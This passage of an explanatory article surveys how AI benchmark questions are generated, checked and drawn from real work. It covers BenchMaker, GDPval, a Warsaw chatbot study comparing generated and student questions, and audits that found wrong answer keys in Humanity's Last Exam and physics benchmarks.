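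The tested model must also answer without the document, which is a problem when the document is very recent. Two of the three documents in the study appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models had to "puzzle out what the likely answers are". Such a test can't reward memorization, but it may reward good guessing more than knowledge. Shashidhar and colleagues intended their recent documents to be available to models during the test. Models then don't have to guess, but the question writer loses the advantage of having the document, and the test becomes one of reading comprehension.

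Majurski and Matuszek don't yet consider their method suitable for testing the most capable models. They think it is more useful for testing the weaker, cheaper models that many applications run on.

### Writing from a specification

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) present BenchMaker, a tool that needs no source document. It writes multiple-choice questions with worked solutions from a short description of the ability to be tested. They object that earlier generators, including the one by Perez and colleagues, depended on existing benchmarks or task-specific designs.

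The researchers first asked GPT-4o mini for questions and had another model judge whether these were clear and had correct answers. On a scale where human-written benchmarks score 1, the questions scored 0.89 for academic knowledge, 0.86 for common sense and 0.67 for mathematics. GPT-4o mini had no source to copy answers from, so it had to solve its own problems, and it often failed in mathematics.

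GPT-4o mini was a small model, and today's best models would make far fewer mistakes at this level. But they would still struggle to write reliable answers to problems at the limit of their ability, and a benchmark for the best models needs such problems.

The questions were also repetitive, and the model had little sense of how hard they were. For academic knowledge, the correlation between the difficulty that Yuan and colleagues requested and the actual difficulty was 0.02. BenchMaker tries to fix all three problems:

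1. It draws random attributes from a list that a model prepared earlier and builds the question around them, which adds variety.
2. It writes the question, solution, options and answer one at a time, checks each, and starts again if it finds an error.
3. It answers the finished question several times, as a test taker would. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the two solutions and chooses between them.
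4. It takes the share of attempts that disagreed with the key as an estimate of difficulty. For academic knowledge, this raised the correlation with actual difficulty to 0.42.
5. It uses the hardest questions so far as examples and tries to write a harder one, with advice such as adding more reasoning steps.
6. It writes five candidates each time and keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from the examples.

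Steps 2 and 3 raised the reliability score in mathematics from 0.62 to 1.02, about the same as for human-written questions. The score fell to 0.93 after Yuan and colleagues added the steps that push for harder questions, possibly because a question with a wrong answer key looks hard, as in adversarial filtering. If step 3 misses the error, the flawed question becomes an example for the next question.

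### Drafting too many and keeping the best

Because drafts cost so little, a builder can generate far more questions than the benchmark needs and discard most of them. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 questions, 200 of them faulty, and a filter removes 160 of the faulty ones but also 240 of the 800 good ones. That leaves 560 good questions and 40 faulty ones, so the faulty share falls from 20% to under 7%. At half a cent each, the discarded good questions cost $1.20, a loss that would be much harder to accept if professors had written them.

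The quality of the final questions depends on the filter. Generating more drafts with the same filter produces more questions but the same share of faulty ones. Programs can reliably detect bad formatting, invented quotations and near-duplicates. But to check whether an answer is right, the builder usually has to ask another model, or the same one again, and that model may share the misunderstanding that caused the error.

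Yuan and colleagues compared their model judge with their own reading of 80 questions. They found six faulty questions, three with the wrong answer key and three with no correct option. The judge flagged five questions, but only three of those were among the six. It also tended to find more faults when its analysis was longer, even in mathematics problems that the researchers had assumed were all sound, so they adjusted its scores for length.

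A builder who filters questions only for errors will also tend to favour safe ones, and won't notice that the questions have become dull. When Shashidhar and colleagues compared generators, human annotators accepted 96% of o3-mini's questions, the highest share, but its questions were the least varied because many covered routine points. Qwen2.5 32B's questions were the most varied, and annotators accepted 81% of them. DeepSeek V3 did well on both measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

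### What the questions cost and what builders checked

The published costs cover only the computing, and the human checks used different questions and standards.

| | Source of the answers | Computing cost | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shashidhar and colleagues | Documents | Under $15 for question sets in seven subjects | Three annotators judged each of 2,000 questions and accepted about 85% |
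| Majurski and Matuszek | Documents | About $16 per run with GPT-4.1, half of it for writing the questions | The researchers read 120 questions and found 111 sound, with correct answers |
| Yuan and colleagues | The model itself | About 0.5 cents per question with GPT-4o mini, 8.4 cents with GPT-4o | The researchers read 80 questions and found 74 without a fault |

The standard errors that Shashidhar and colleagues report imply that the seven sets contained about 5,600 questions, so each question cost less than 0.3 cents. Paying more doesn't necessarily help. In mathematics, GPT-4o cost Yuan and colleagues about 17 times as much per question as GPT-4o mini and was no more reliable.

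For the 85% in the first row, annotators judged whether each question was clear and sensible and whether the passage could answer it. The published criteria don't explicitly cover whether the model's own answer was right, so the figure is not the share of correct answer keys. All three teams also compared models' scores on generated and human-written benchmarks, which tests the benchmark as a whole rather than its individual questions.

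Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark can contain some faulty questions without much harm. If two models do equally well on the faulty questions, those questions shrink the gap between the models but can't reverse it. With 7.5% of questions faulty, a true lead of 10 percentage points would appear as 9.25. The argument fails if one model tends to make the same mistakes as the generator, because that model then earns marks for its mistakes.

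Even so, generated questions cost far less than human-written ones. Humanity's Last Exam paid $500 for each of its smaller prizes, enough to generate 100,000 questions at BenchMaker's rate. Yuan and colleagues list the cost of human-written benchmarks only as "high".

Human review reduces this cost advantage. Even a three-minute review, about as quick as those for Humanity's Last Exam, costs $3 at an assumed wage of $60 an hour, or 600 times the cost of writing the question with BenchMaker. Generation makes writing almost free, but anyone who wants a specialist to vouch for every answer still has to pay for most of the specialist's reading time.

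### Models draft, experts check

If expert time is the main expense, it makes sense for models to draft the questions and for experts to do only the work that models do badly. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this in different ways.

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) started with business school teaching cases and their solutions, which experts had already written. Each case describes a decision at a real or fictional organisation, and instructors receive the solution. The solutions record some of the judgement that a textbook might leave out. In one question, a hospital's chief medical officer needs advice on whether to promote a division chief who does excellent clinical work but clashes with the hospital's collaborative culture.

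Gemini 2.5 models extracted questions and reference answers from the instructors' solutions. Patel and colleagues excluded any question that the solution didn't explicitly answer. The models then rewrote the questions so that each made sense on its own, and an automatic check removed poor extractions. People reviewed every question and reference answer in the final benchmark, which has 615 questions from 238 cases. A model turned each reference answer into a rubric, averaging nearly 14 criteria.

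Working from an expert's reasoning gives the generator the same advantage as working from a textbook. Patel and colleagues argue that specialists in other fields could also supply cases and solutions without any technical training, and leave the rest to the software. Publishers also restrict access to the cases, which makes them less likely to leak into training data. A search of five large public collections of training data found no copies, although nobody outside the AI companies can search their private data. However, the restrictions also prevent other researchers from freely inspecting all of the benchmark.

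People checked only a sample of the rubrics. Three annotators who had graded at business schools wrote their own rubric for each sampled question and used it to grade a response before they saw the model's. The order matters because someone who reads the model's rubric first may find it reasonable and not notice what it leaves out. The annotators rated all the automatic rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the published figures come from only the ten assignments that all three judged.

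Each rubric also follows one instructor's solution. Patel and colleagues classify 339 of the 615 questions as subjective, and on those a response can lose marks for recommending a different but defensible course of action.

In *OfficeTown*, models produced even the work on which the tasks were based. The researchers described an organisation, and models played its staff, sending each other requests, files and corrections over simulated weeks or months. The researchers then edited some of these requests into tasks. A model drafted each rubric from the task and its files, using human-written examples as a guide, and a separate model-based review checked for mistakes and gaps.

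The 71 experts reviewed the resulting tasks and rubrics. They were told to check whether each task was realistic and feasible, whether the files contained enough information or gave away the answer, and whether the rubric allowed for other valid solutions. They recommended 3,842 changes to criteria, asking the builders to edit, remove, merge or split them. They also rated how important criteria were, which affects the benchmark's weighted score. Weights start at 25 for critical criteria and 3 for optional ones. However, models proposed some of the final ratings.

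| Step | Patel and colleagues | *OfficeTown* |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Experts wrote the cases and solutions | Models simulated the work, starting from public and invented documents |
| Question or task | Models extracted and rewrote it | Models produced the request and the researchers edited it |
| First draft of the rubric | A model wrote it | A model wrote it |
| Human review of questions or tasks | People reviewed all of them | Experts reviewed nearly all of them at some stage |
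| Human review of rubrics | Annotators reviewed a sample | Experts reviewed drafts, which the builders later adapted |

The experts in *OfficeTown* recommended about 12 changes for every 100 draft criteria. Perhaps the models drafted most criteria well enough to need no changes. But the experts had about 450 criteria each to review, and some may have approved weak ones that looked reasonable at a glance. To check how carefully the experts reviewed the drafts, the builders could have had some of them write rubrics before seeing the drafts, as Patel and colleagues did, or planted faulty criteria and counted how many the experts caught.

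XpertBench has experts rewrite the drafted rubrics, which takes much more of their time. Patel and colleagues had 615 questions to review but more than 8,000 criteria, so a builder who wants to save money will be tempted to spend less on the rubrics, even though they determine the score.

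## The case for tasks taken from real work and real users

Experts or other models write most benchmark questions only to test a model, and nobody needs the answers. Some researchers think this matters more than occasional errors in the answer key, because a model can do well on such questions and still be little help to the people who use it. They would rather use tasks that people already ask for, taken from workplaces, websites and chatbots.

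Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *UQ* that as models improve, exam writers make their questions harder, and the harder questions look less like what users ask. Bean and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions, the format of MMLU and GPQA, rarely resemble real use. An article from the University of Sydney, *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), argues that rising scores on that exam show only that models have got better at the kinds of questions it contains. That claim is too strong, since a model that knows more chemistry is more useful to chemists, but the exam can't measure how much more useful.

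Generated questions have a different weakness. The generator usually starts from a document, so its questions cover whatever the document contains, including parts no reader cares about.

### How GDPval turns jobs into tasks

OpenAI based GDPval, one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, on people's jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages that consist mainly of digital tasks, as classified by GPT-4o. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and concierges.

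They then recruited people who had done those jobs. Applicants needed at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and management, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants contributed to the full set, and the experts had 14 years' experience on average.

Each expert turned a piece of their own work into a task. Each task consists of a request, often with the files needed to carry it out, and the finished work product, which graders later compare with the model's. In one task described in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), the model works in federal grant management and has to produce a tool for assessing how risky each applicant is. About two thirds of the tasks came with at least one reference file, such as a spreadsheet, a design drawing or an audio recording, and one task had 38.

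A model screened each submission first. It checked that the task belonged to the occupation, that someone could do it mainly on a computer, and that it wasn't too simple, but the experts were free to ignore its advice. At least three people, and on average five, then reviewed the task:

1. A generalist checked that it followed the project's rules.
2. Someone from the same occupation judged whether it was representative, and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided.
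3. Another expert sent it back to the author for revision until it met the standard.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. Experts gave the tasks in the full set an average of 4.4 out of 5 for representativeness. They rated each task separately, so the average doesn't show that the tasks together represent the occupation. For example, the five public tasks for nurses are too few to cover a nurse's work, and the procedure doesn't match the mix of tasks to how often nurses do each one.

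Two of the rules skew the mix of tasks in opposite directions. The screening model flagged tasks that looked like five minutes' work, though such tasks make up much of anyone's day. Models did best against the human experts on tasks that took less than two hours, so leaving out the quick ones probably understates how much ordinary work models can do. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that depend on extensive unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. Many of these would be hard or impossible for a model, so leaving them out makes models look more capable than they are.

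### GDPWorks and the expert who uses AI

Snorkel AI, a data company, has since written 83 similar tasks, called GDPWorks. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, presents the set. It adds 36 occupations missing from GDPval, such as bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers. The median task has six reference files, compared with one for the public GDPval tasks, so a model has more material to work through.

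The tasks also seem to take longer. Zeinali and colleagues give a median of 4.0 hours for GDPWorks and 2.34 hours for GDPval. But OpenAI's experts put the median for the same 220 GDPval tasks at 5 hours, so such estimates can differ by a factor of two. The comparison therefore depends on how consistent Snorkel's estimates are.

GDPWorks includes two finished versions of each task, one by an expert working without AI and one by a different expert who used it. Snorkel also produced both versions for the public GDPval tasks, and Zeinali and colleagues used these to test GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. According to an LLM judge, GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted experts only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. Realism therefore also matters when choosing the human baseline. As more professionals work with AI, we will learn less about whether a model can replace anyone by comparing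 it with people who don't use AI.

### Asking as a colleague would

GDPval's requests are more complete than most real ones. Graders judged 89% of the public tasks well specified, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that at work it often takes effort to find out what the task is. To test this, they cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

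*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) is a benchmark of 70 brief requests about spreadsheets, written by professionals in 13 fields as they would ask a colleague. In one, the writer asks where to find "the DC auxiliary power cabinet. it should start +MDY...". The workbook has about 16,000 filled cells, and the label is in a picture pasted onto one of the sheets. Fifty-eight of the requests don't contain the word "tab" or "sheet". In 14 tasks, the model has to detect that the request contains a wrong figure or that part of it can't be answered from the file.

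The tasks are realistically worded, but they aren't a realistic selection of work, because each author started from a workflow in which models had failed them. An attempt also passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. As with XpertBench, the top score (38.3%, by Gemini 4 Argon) therefore doesn't show how much ordinary work a model can handle.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) asks contributors for tasks that are both realistic and complex. The tasks must match professional practice, use the software that experts would use, and take an expert substantial time. The instructions give "Apply a color filter in DaVinci" (a video-editing program) as an example that is too narrow, and moving a running cheetah into a video of a different race as a better one. A video editor probably adjusts colours every day but rarely, if ever, moves a cheetah between videos. The cheetah task tests more skills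 and may well be the better test of an AI agent, but it is less realistic if realism is judged by how often professionals do the task.

### Questions that somebody wanted answered

Other benchmark builders collect existing requests instead of instructing authors to write new ones. *ShellBench* (2026) bases its tasks on requests that people made in their personal lives, and *DAYJOB* (2026) describes the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects.

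Nie and colleagues point out that such collections tend to be easy, because people mostly ask common questions that models already answer well. Their benchmark, UQ, consists of 500 unanswered questions that people posted on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started with about three million such questions and used simple rules to remove 99%, keeping only those that were at least two years old and had plenty of views and votes. Language models then screened out questions that seemed unclear, subjective or too easy, and human reviewers helped choose the final set.

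The people who posted these questions wanted to know the answers, and the difficulty isn't contrived. But Nie and colleagues kept only 0.02% of the questions they started with, and they selected those for being hard. The final set is realistic in content and wording but, like the other benchmarks here, doesn't reflect how often people ask such questions.

### Generated questions against students' questions

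Frequency can matter a great deal, as Kucia and Gawlik (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*. They worked on a chatbot for students at a mathematics and computing faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from fetched documents, here the faculty's web pages and PDFs. Builders of such systems often test them on questions generated from the same documents, because there are no users yet.

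Kucia and Gawlik generated 1,851 questions with the default interface of Google's Gemini Notebook. They also surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know about their studies. After removing duplicates, Kucia and Gawlik had 322 questions from 89 students.

| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 1,851 | 322 |
| **Mean length** | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
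| **Most common topic** | Syllabi and electives (19.1%) | Class schedule (27.0%) |
| **No single source page** | 0% | 49% |
| **Different pages or documents needed** | 165 | 53 |
| **Share that needed one of the top three pages** | 15.1% | 44.4% |

The last two figures for students cover only the 165 questions that had a source page. A quarter of those needed the academic calendar. Only 8.3% of the generated questions were about class schedules, and none were in the academic calendar category. Internships made up about four times as large a share of Gemini Notebook's questions as of the students', and thesis procedures five times as large a share. One generated question asked what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Session end date?" and "Timetable?".

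The 49% of questions without a single source page depended on personal circumstances or live data, or were too vague to match to one document. A good chatbot would ask for details, refer the student to a person, or admit that it doesn't know. A benchmark in which every question comes from a document never tests for these responses.

### How the generated questions misled the choice of retriever

The retriever is the part of a RAG system that finds the documents. Kucia and Gawlik tested three. Two used dense retrieval, which compares the meaning of a question with the meaning of each passage, one with the ChromaDB database and the other with Qdrant. The third was a hybrid that also matched exact keywords. The table shows how often the right page was among the first five results.

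| Retriever | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, dense | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, dense | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

A builder who tested only on the generated questions would choose the hybrid, because it found the right page more often than either dense retriever. That advantage disappeared on the students' questions. Keyword matching works best when a question contains many of the words on the page, and a one-word question like "Timetable?" gives it little to match. The hybrid also took 1.7 times as long as dense retrieval in the same database and eight times as long as ChromaDB, so choosing it would have made students wait longer without improving retrieval.

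Dense retrieval in Qdrant found the right page for 90 of the 165 questions from students and the hybrid for 87, a difference that could easily be chance. Kucia and Gawlik therefore overstate the result when they write that the ranking inverts. It is safer to say that the three retrievers tied, which is still a good reason to use the fastest one.

Kucia and Gawlik also tried a system that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages. It scored 54.5% on the students' questions, as high as the best retriever, and 23.3% on the generated ones. The comparison slightly favors this system, because they identified the popular pages from the same questions they scored. Still, a score of around 54% on the students' questions is poor evidence that a retriever uses the meaning of a question. The generated questions better test whether it can find rarely requested pages. Kucia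 and Gawlik therefore recommend using both sets, but choosing a retriever by its score on the students' questions.

Besides being less realistic, the generated set is much larger and has a different mix of topics, but neither difference fully explains the gap. When the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the hybrid never scored below 82.4%. Scores also fell in six of the seven largest categories that the two sets shared. The exception was class schedules, where the students' short questions easily matched the main schedule page, while the generated ones were needlessly complicated.

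The study has several limits:

- It covers one chatbot at one faculty, and students elsewhere may ask about a wider range of things.
- The students answered a survey. Logs of a working chatbot would be better evidence, since people may write less in a survey box than they would to a chatbot that could help them. The average of 6.8 words may therefore be too low.
- Many students contributed several questions, so the 322 are not independent, although the statistical tests treat them as if they were.
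- Two people who had helped to assemble the documents matched the questions to pages. They divided the questions between them and discussed only some of the harder cases, so there is no measure of their agreement.
- Gemini Notebook ran with its default settings. Nobody told it to write short questions, or to write more of them about timetables.

### Steering the generator towards real users

If generated questions are too long and too evenly spread, the builder can ask for different ones. Filice, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) developed a tool for this purpose, DataMorgana, which they describe in *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*.

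A person running DataMorgana first lists the types of users and questions they expect, describing each in plain language. For a health service, the users might be patients, doctors and public health officials. The phrasing might be a natural question of fewer than ten words, or a web search of fewer than seven. Each type gets a probability, such as 50% for novices and 50% for experts. To write a question, DataMorgana picks a document, draws one type from each list according to the probabilities, and prompts a language model for a question that fits them all.

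This does change the style of the questions. Filice and colleagues tried it on research papers about coronaviruses, for which biomedical experts had already written questions such as "What is RANBP2?". A plain instruction to a model produced long questions, including one about the main routes of transmission in the early Wuhan outbreak and which of them mattered more. With three lines of settings, DataMorgana produced "When do RSV infections peak in children?".

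However, Filice and colleagues had a sample of the experts' questions to guide the settings, while a builder with no users has to guess. In Warsaw, the settings would have needed to specify that questions average seven words and that a quarter concern the class schedule. The faculty's staff might have known about the schedule, but they probably would not have guessed that only 1.2% of students' questions would be about thesis procedures.

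Some of the gap would remain even with perfect settings. DataMorgana's published procedure doesn't weight documents by how often people need them, so the academic calendar would come up no more often than any other page. It also requires that every question be answerable from its document alone, which rules out the half of the students' questions that had no source page.

Filice and colleagues measured success mainly by diversity, and on most measures DataMorgana's questions were more varied than those of three other methods. Variety is useful for testing a whole collection, but the Warsaw students kept asking about the same few pages, so a realistic benchmark of their questions would be repetitive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions and also rated their quality, and Filice and colleagues didn't compare the results with real usage logs. A more direct check of realism is to show people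 from the intended audience pairs of questions, without revealing the sources, and ask which is more realistic. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) did this with researchers and search queries.

Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, studied what information a model needs about users to generate benchmark questions. They worked with social workers in US schools who use chatbots to reflect on what they see in classrooms. In one version, they gave the model a two-sentence description of the work and three examples. In the other, they added a detailed template, which six social workers had helped to refine, describing who uses the chatbot, what their messages always contain and what varies.

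Six social workers, three of whom had worked on the template, then read five messages from each version, and five of the six preferred the version with the template. They recognised the situations in both versions, but the versions differed in whether the social workers would have consulted a chatbot about them. The simpler version included isolated incidents, such as a teacher not helping a child open a snack bag. One social worker said they would first look for a pattern across several observations, and would never consult a chatbot about something that needed immediate action. Neither a document about classrooms nor a list of user types would show when social workers would consult a chatbot.

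Truong, Johnson and colleagues also removed parts of the template to see which mattered. The short description of who uses the system contributed most to realistic content, according to an automatic measure. But that measure compares the generated messages with 16 examples that social workers wrote together and revised carefully. Social workers don't write to a chatbot that way on a busy day, so examples that practitioners write for researchers can be unrealistic too.

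The easiest remedy is to ask some users. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch, which don't need formal labels. In a sample of 100, a topic that accounts for 27% of demand would usually make up between 18% and 36% of the questions. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that users ask about timetables more often than internships, and a builder could use it to set DataMorgana's probabilities.

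### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), challenges the assumptions made so far that a benchmark has to be hard to be worth running and that realism is an extra demand. The paper notes that AI has reached gold-medal level at the ICPC World Finals, a programming competition for university students, while leading models still make mistakes on tasks that almost anyone can do.

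The researchers began with social media posts in which people showed off silly errors by new models, then wrote their own prompts of the same kinds. Reviewers checked that each task was simple to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure would look absurd. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers grouped the final 544 prompts into families of four closely related ones.

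The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and given several attempts they could solve every family. By these usual measures the benchmark is nearly useless, because the models have almost no room to improve. Kelly and colleagues also counted only the families in which a model succeeded consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants. On this stricter measure the same five models averaged 85.8% and were easier to tell apart, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The differences among 18 models were far wider.

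For many uses, a model's reliability on easy tasks matters more than its ability to do hard ones. A company that uses a model to read 10,000 delivery labels a day will care more about the 300 labels it gets wrong at 97% accuracy than about whether it can do graduate physics. Easy questions can therefore be good benchmark questions if they test tasks that people expect a model to get right every time.

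The exam isn't a sample of everyday requests, though. Another prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which hardly anyone would need to know. The reviewers checked that people could solve each task, but not whether they would ask for it. Each original prompt also had to draw a wrong answer from at least one of five models in four attempts, so this exam, too, uses a form of adversarial filtering. It shows that models are unreliable on some simple tasks, particularly visual ones, which produced 73% of the wrong answers, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would run into the problem.

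### What realism costs

Real requests are often vague, which makes them hard to grade fairly. If a manager asks for "the numbers for Thursday", a model may produce a good report on the wrong numbers. *BizCompass* (2026), a business benchmark, requires clear scenarios because a model that has to assume missing conditions is guessing rather than reasoning. But most jobs involve guessing well what a colleague means. GDP.xlsx handles vague requests partly by making sure that the file contains the missing information. That works for a cabinet number, but not for a manager's unstated preferences.

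Privacy is another obstacle. The most realistic tasks involve patients' records, clients' accounts and colleagues' emails, which nobody can publish. GDPval uses fictitious names for private individuals, and GDP.xlsx uses public data or files modelled on real work files. Substitutes can lack the errors, outdated tabs and odd abbreviations that make real files difficult, unless someone puts them back. Logs of users' questions raise the same problem. Kucia and Gawlik ran a survey because their chatbot had no users yet, but they also found that organisations with working chatbots rarely release logs matched to source pages.

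Grading is slow as well. UQ has no answer key, because nobody knew the answers to its questions. Nie and colleagues use models to weed out wrong answers, but people still have to confirm the right ones. For GDPval, experts compared each model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. With three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, the 220 public tasks require 1,980 comparisons for every model, about a year of full-time work for one person. OpenAI's automatic grader is much faster, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Experts have to grade GDPval again for each new model, whereas an exam's answer key can be reused for any number of models.

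## How often expert-written questions have wrong answers

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key count against every model tested on it. Since 2025, several teams have had specialists recheck well-known expert-written benchmarks. The specialists found faults in between about 15% and 60% of the questions, depending on the benchmark and on what counted as a fault. Some teams counted only wrong answers, while others also counted questions that were ambiguous or lacked information needed to solve them.

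### The dispute over chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, tested its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and noticed errors in the questions. It had specialists in both fields check the answers and the question writers' explanations against published research, with some help from AI. In July 2025 FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

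The company blamed the wrong answers on the incentive to write questions that models would fail. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also cites brief reviews as a cause.

A benchmark answer that conflicts with a published paper may still be right, because the paper may be out of date or the question may concern a special case. But a model that gives the published answer shouldn't be marked wrong unless the question makes clear why that answer doesn't apply.

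Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their HLE paper. They checked a health-focused subset of the questions and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. If one expert's objection is enough, the rate on the same subset rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, so much of the dispute is about how many experts must object. Requiring several objections protects good questions from one mistaken reviewer, but it also lets the majority overrule the only reviewer who knows the relevant paper.

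### A recheck of all 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the whole public set. The team, based at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, published its results in February 2026. It worked in four steps:

1. Outside specialists, mostly researchers with master's degrees or PhDs, judged the question, the answer and the author's worked solution separately.
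2. Several models attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key.
3. In-house experts weighed this evidence and passed a question only if they had positive reasons to think that both question and answer were sound.
4. If a question failed but looked fixable, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs. The in-house experts then chose or combined them.

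Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Another 1,143 passed after repairs, and 689 remained uncertain.

Not all of the nearly three quarters of HLE questions that were repaired or left uncertain had wrong answers. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The uncertain group also reflects the auditors' limits, since they repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and were cautious in fields where correctness is harder to establish. For most of the engineering and humanities answers they didn't pass, they couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

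Scoring depends on the question and the answer, and the team changed one or both in an estimated 26% of the text-only questions. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the set (9.95/38.0). The results for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 give the same estimate. The 26% includes repairs to garbled notation as well as corrected answers, but excludes any errors among the uncertain questions.

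Some of the corrections are clear-cut. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the answer key placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. Other corrections are debatable. A computer science question about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another checks it, asked how often the checker should accept the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because a graphics chip can round the two calculations differently. The auditors changed this to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has run the test could defend the original answer.

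The models' scores rose by roughly 8 to 11 points on the corrected exam, and their order didn't change, apart from one tie. The rise is only partly independent evidence that the corrections are right, because models proposed some of them. If an expert accepted a plausible but wrong answer from a model, other models that make the same mistake would gain a mark.

### Sorting the failures in physics

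A low score can come from the model, the grading or the questions. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, tried to separate these causes on six physics benchmarks. Their team, led from Yale, gave each failure one of three labels:

- **Model error:** the question and key are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and key are sound and the model's answer is right, but the grader rejects it. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key said √6P/18, which is the same quantity.
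- **Benchmark error:** the key is wrong, or the question is ambiguous, contradictory or missing a necessary assumption.

When the question or answer key was defective, the auditors chose the benchmark label even if the model had also made a mistake. The table shows their final verdicts, which they published in September 2026.

| Benchmark | Questions audited | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
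|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202, all failed by GPT-5.6-Sol | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 of 100, all failed by GPT-5.6-Sol | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100, all failed by GPT-5.6-Sol | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100, all failed by GPT-5.6-Sol | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

HLE-Physics consists of the 202 text-only physics questions in HLE. GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each question and never answered 98 of them correctly. Auditors attributed 88% of those failures to faults in the benchmark.

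One question with a wrong answer asked for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, where each θ is the angle between two stars as seen by a fast-moving observer. The author derived the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line and gave −√2 instead of 2 − √2. Neither quantity can be negative, so their ratio can't be either, and a reviewer could have caught the mistake without knowing any relativity.

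The 86 faulty questions are 43% of the text-only physics questions. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the 104 questions that the model solved. The same calculation gives 13% to 26% for PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, which Ansari and colleagues group together as benchmarks drawn mainly from existing exercises and exams.

These verdicts involve some judgement. The reviewers of the HLE questions were physics PhD students. Along with the question, answer key and response, they saw an AI-written preliminary review, which may have made them more sympathetic to the model. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 questions and chose the same label for 60. In 13 of the 24 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other the model, and a third reviewer decided. Even if the model was to blame in all 13, at least 73 of the 98 failures would still be benchmark errors.

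### What the corrected scores measure

Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. They dropped the 86 faulty questions instead of repairing them, so the first score covers 202 questions and the second covers the remaining 116.

A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 right answers, and 78.7% on 116 questions is about 91. The number of right answers hardly changed, and the score rose because the exam got shorter. It would have risen by about as much if the auditors had dropped any 86 of the 98 questions that the model kept failing. The evidence that the dropped questions were bad therefore comes entirely from the auditors' verdicts, and the higher score adds nothing to it.

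Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often answered the dropped questions correctly but was marked wrong because the answer key was wrong. Dropping those questions doesn't unfairly raise the model's score. But where a question was too vague to have one answer, nobody knows how the model would have done on a clear version. The audit also couldn't find questions where the model was marked right for matching a wrong answer key.

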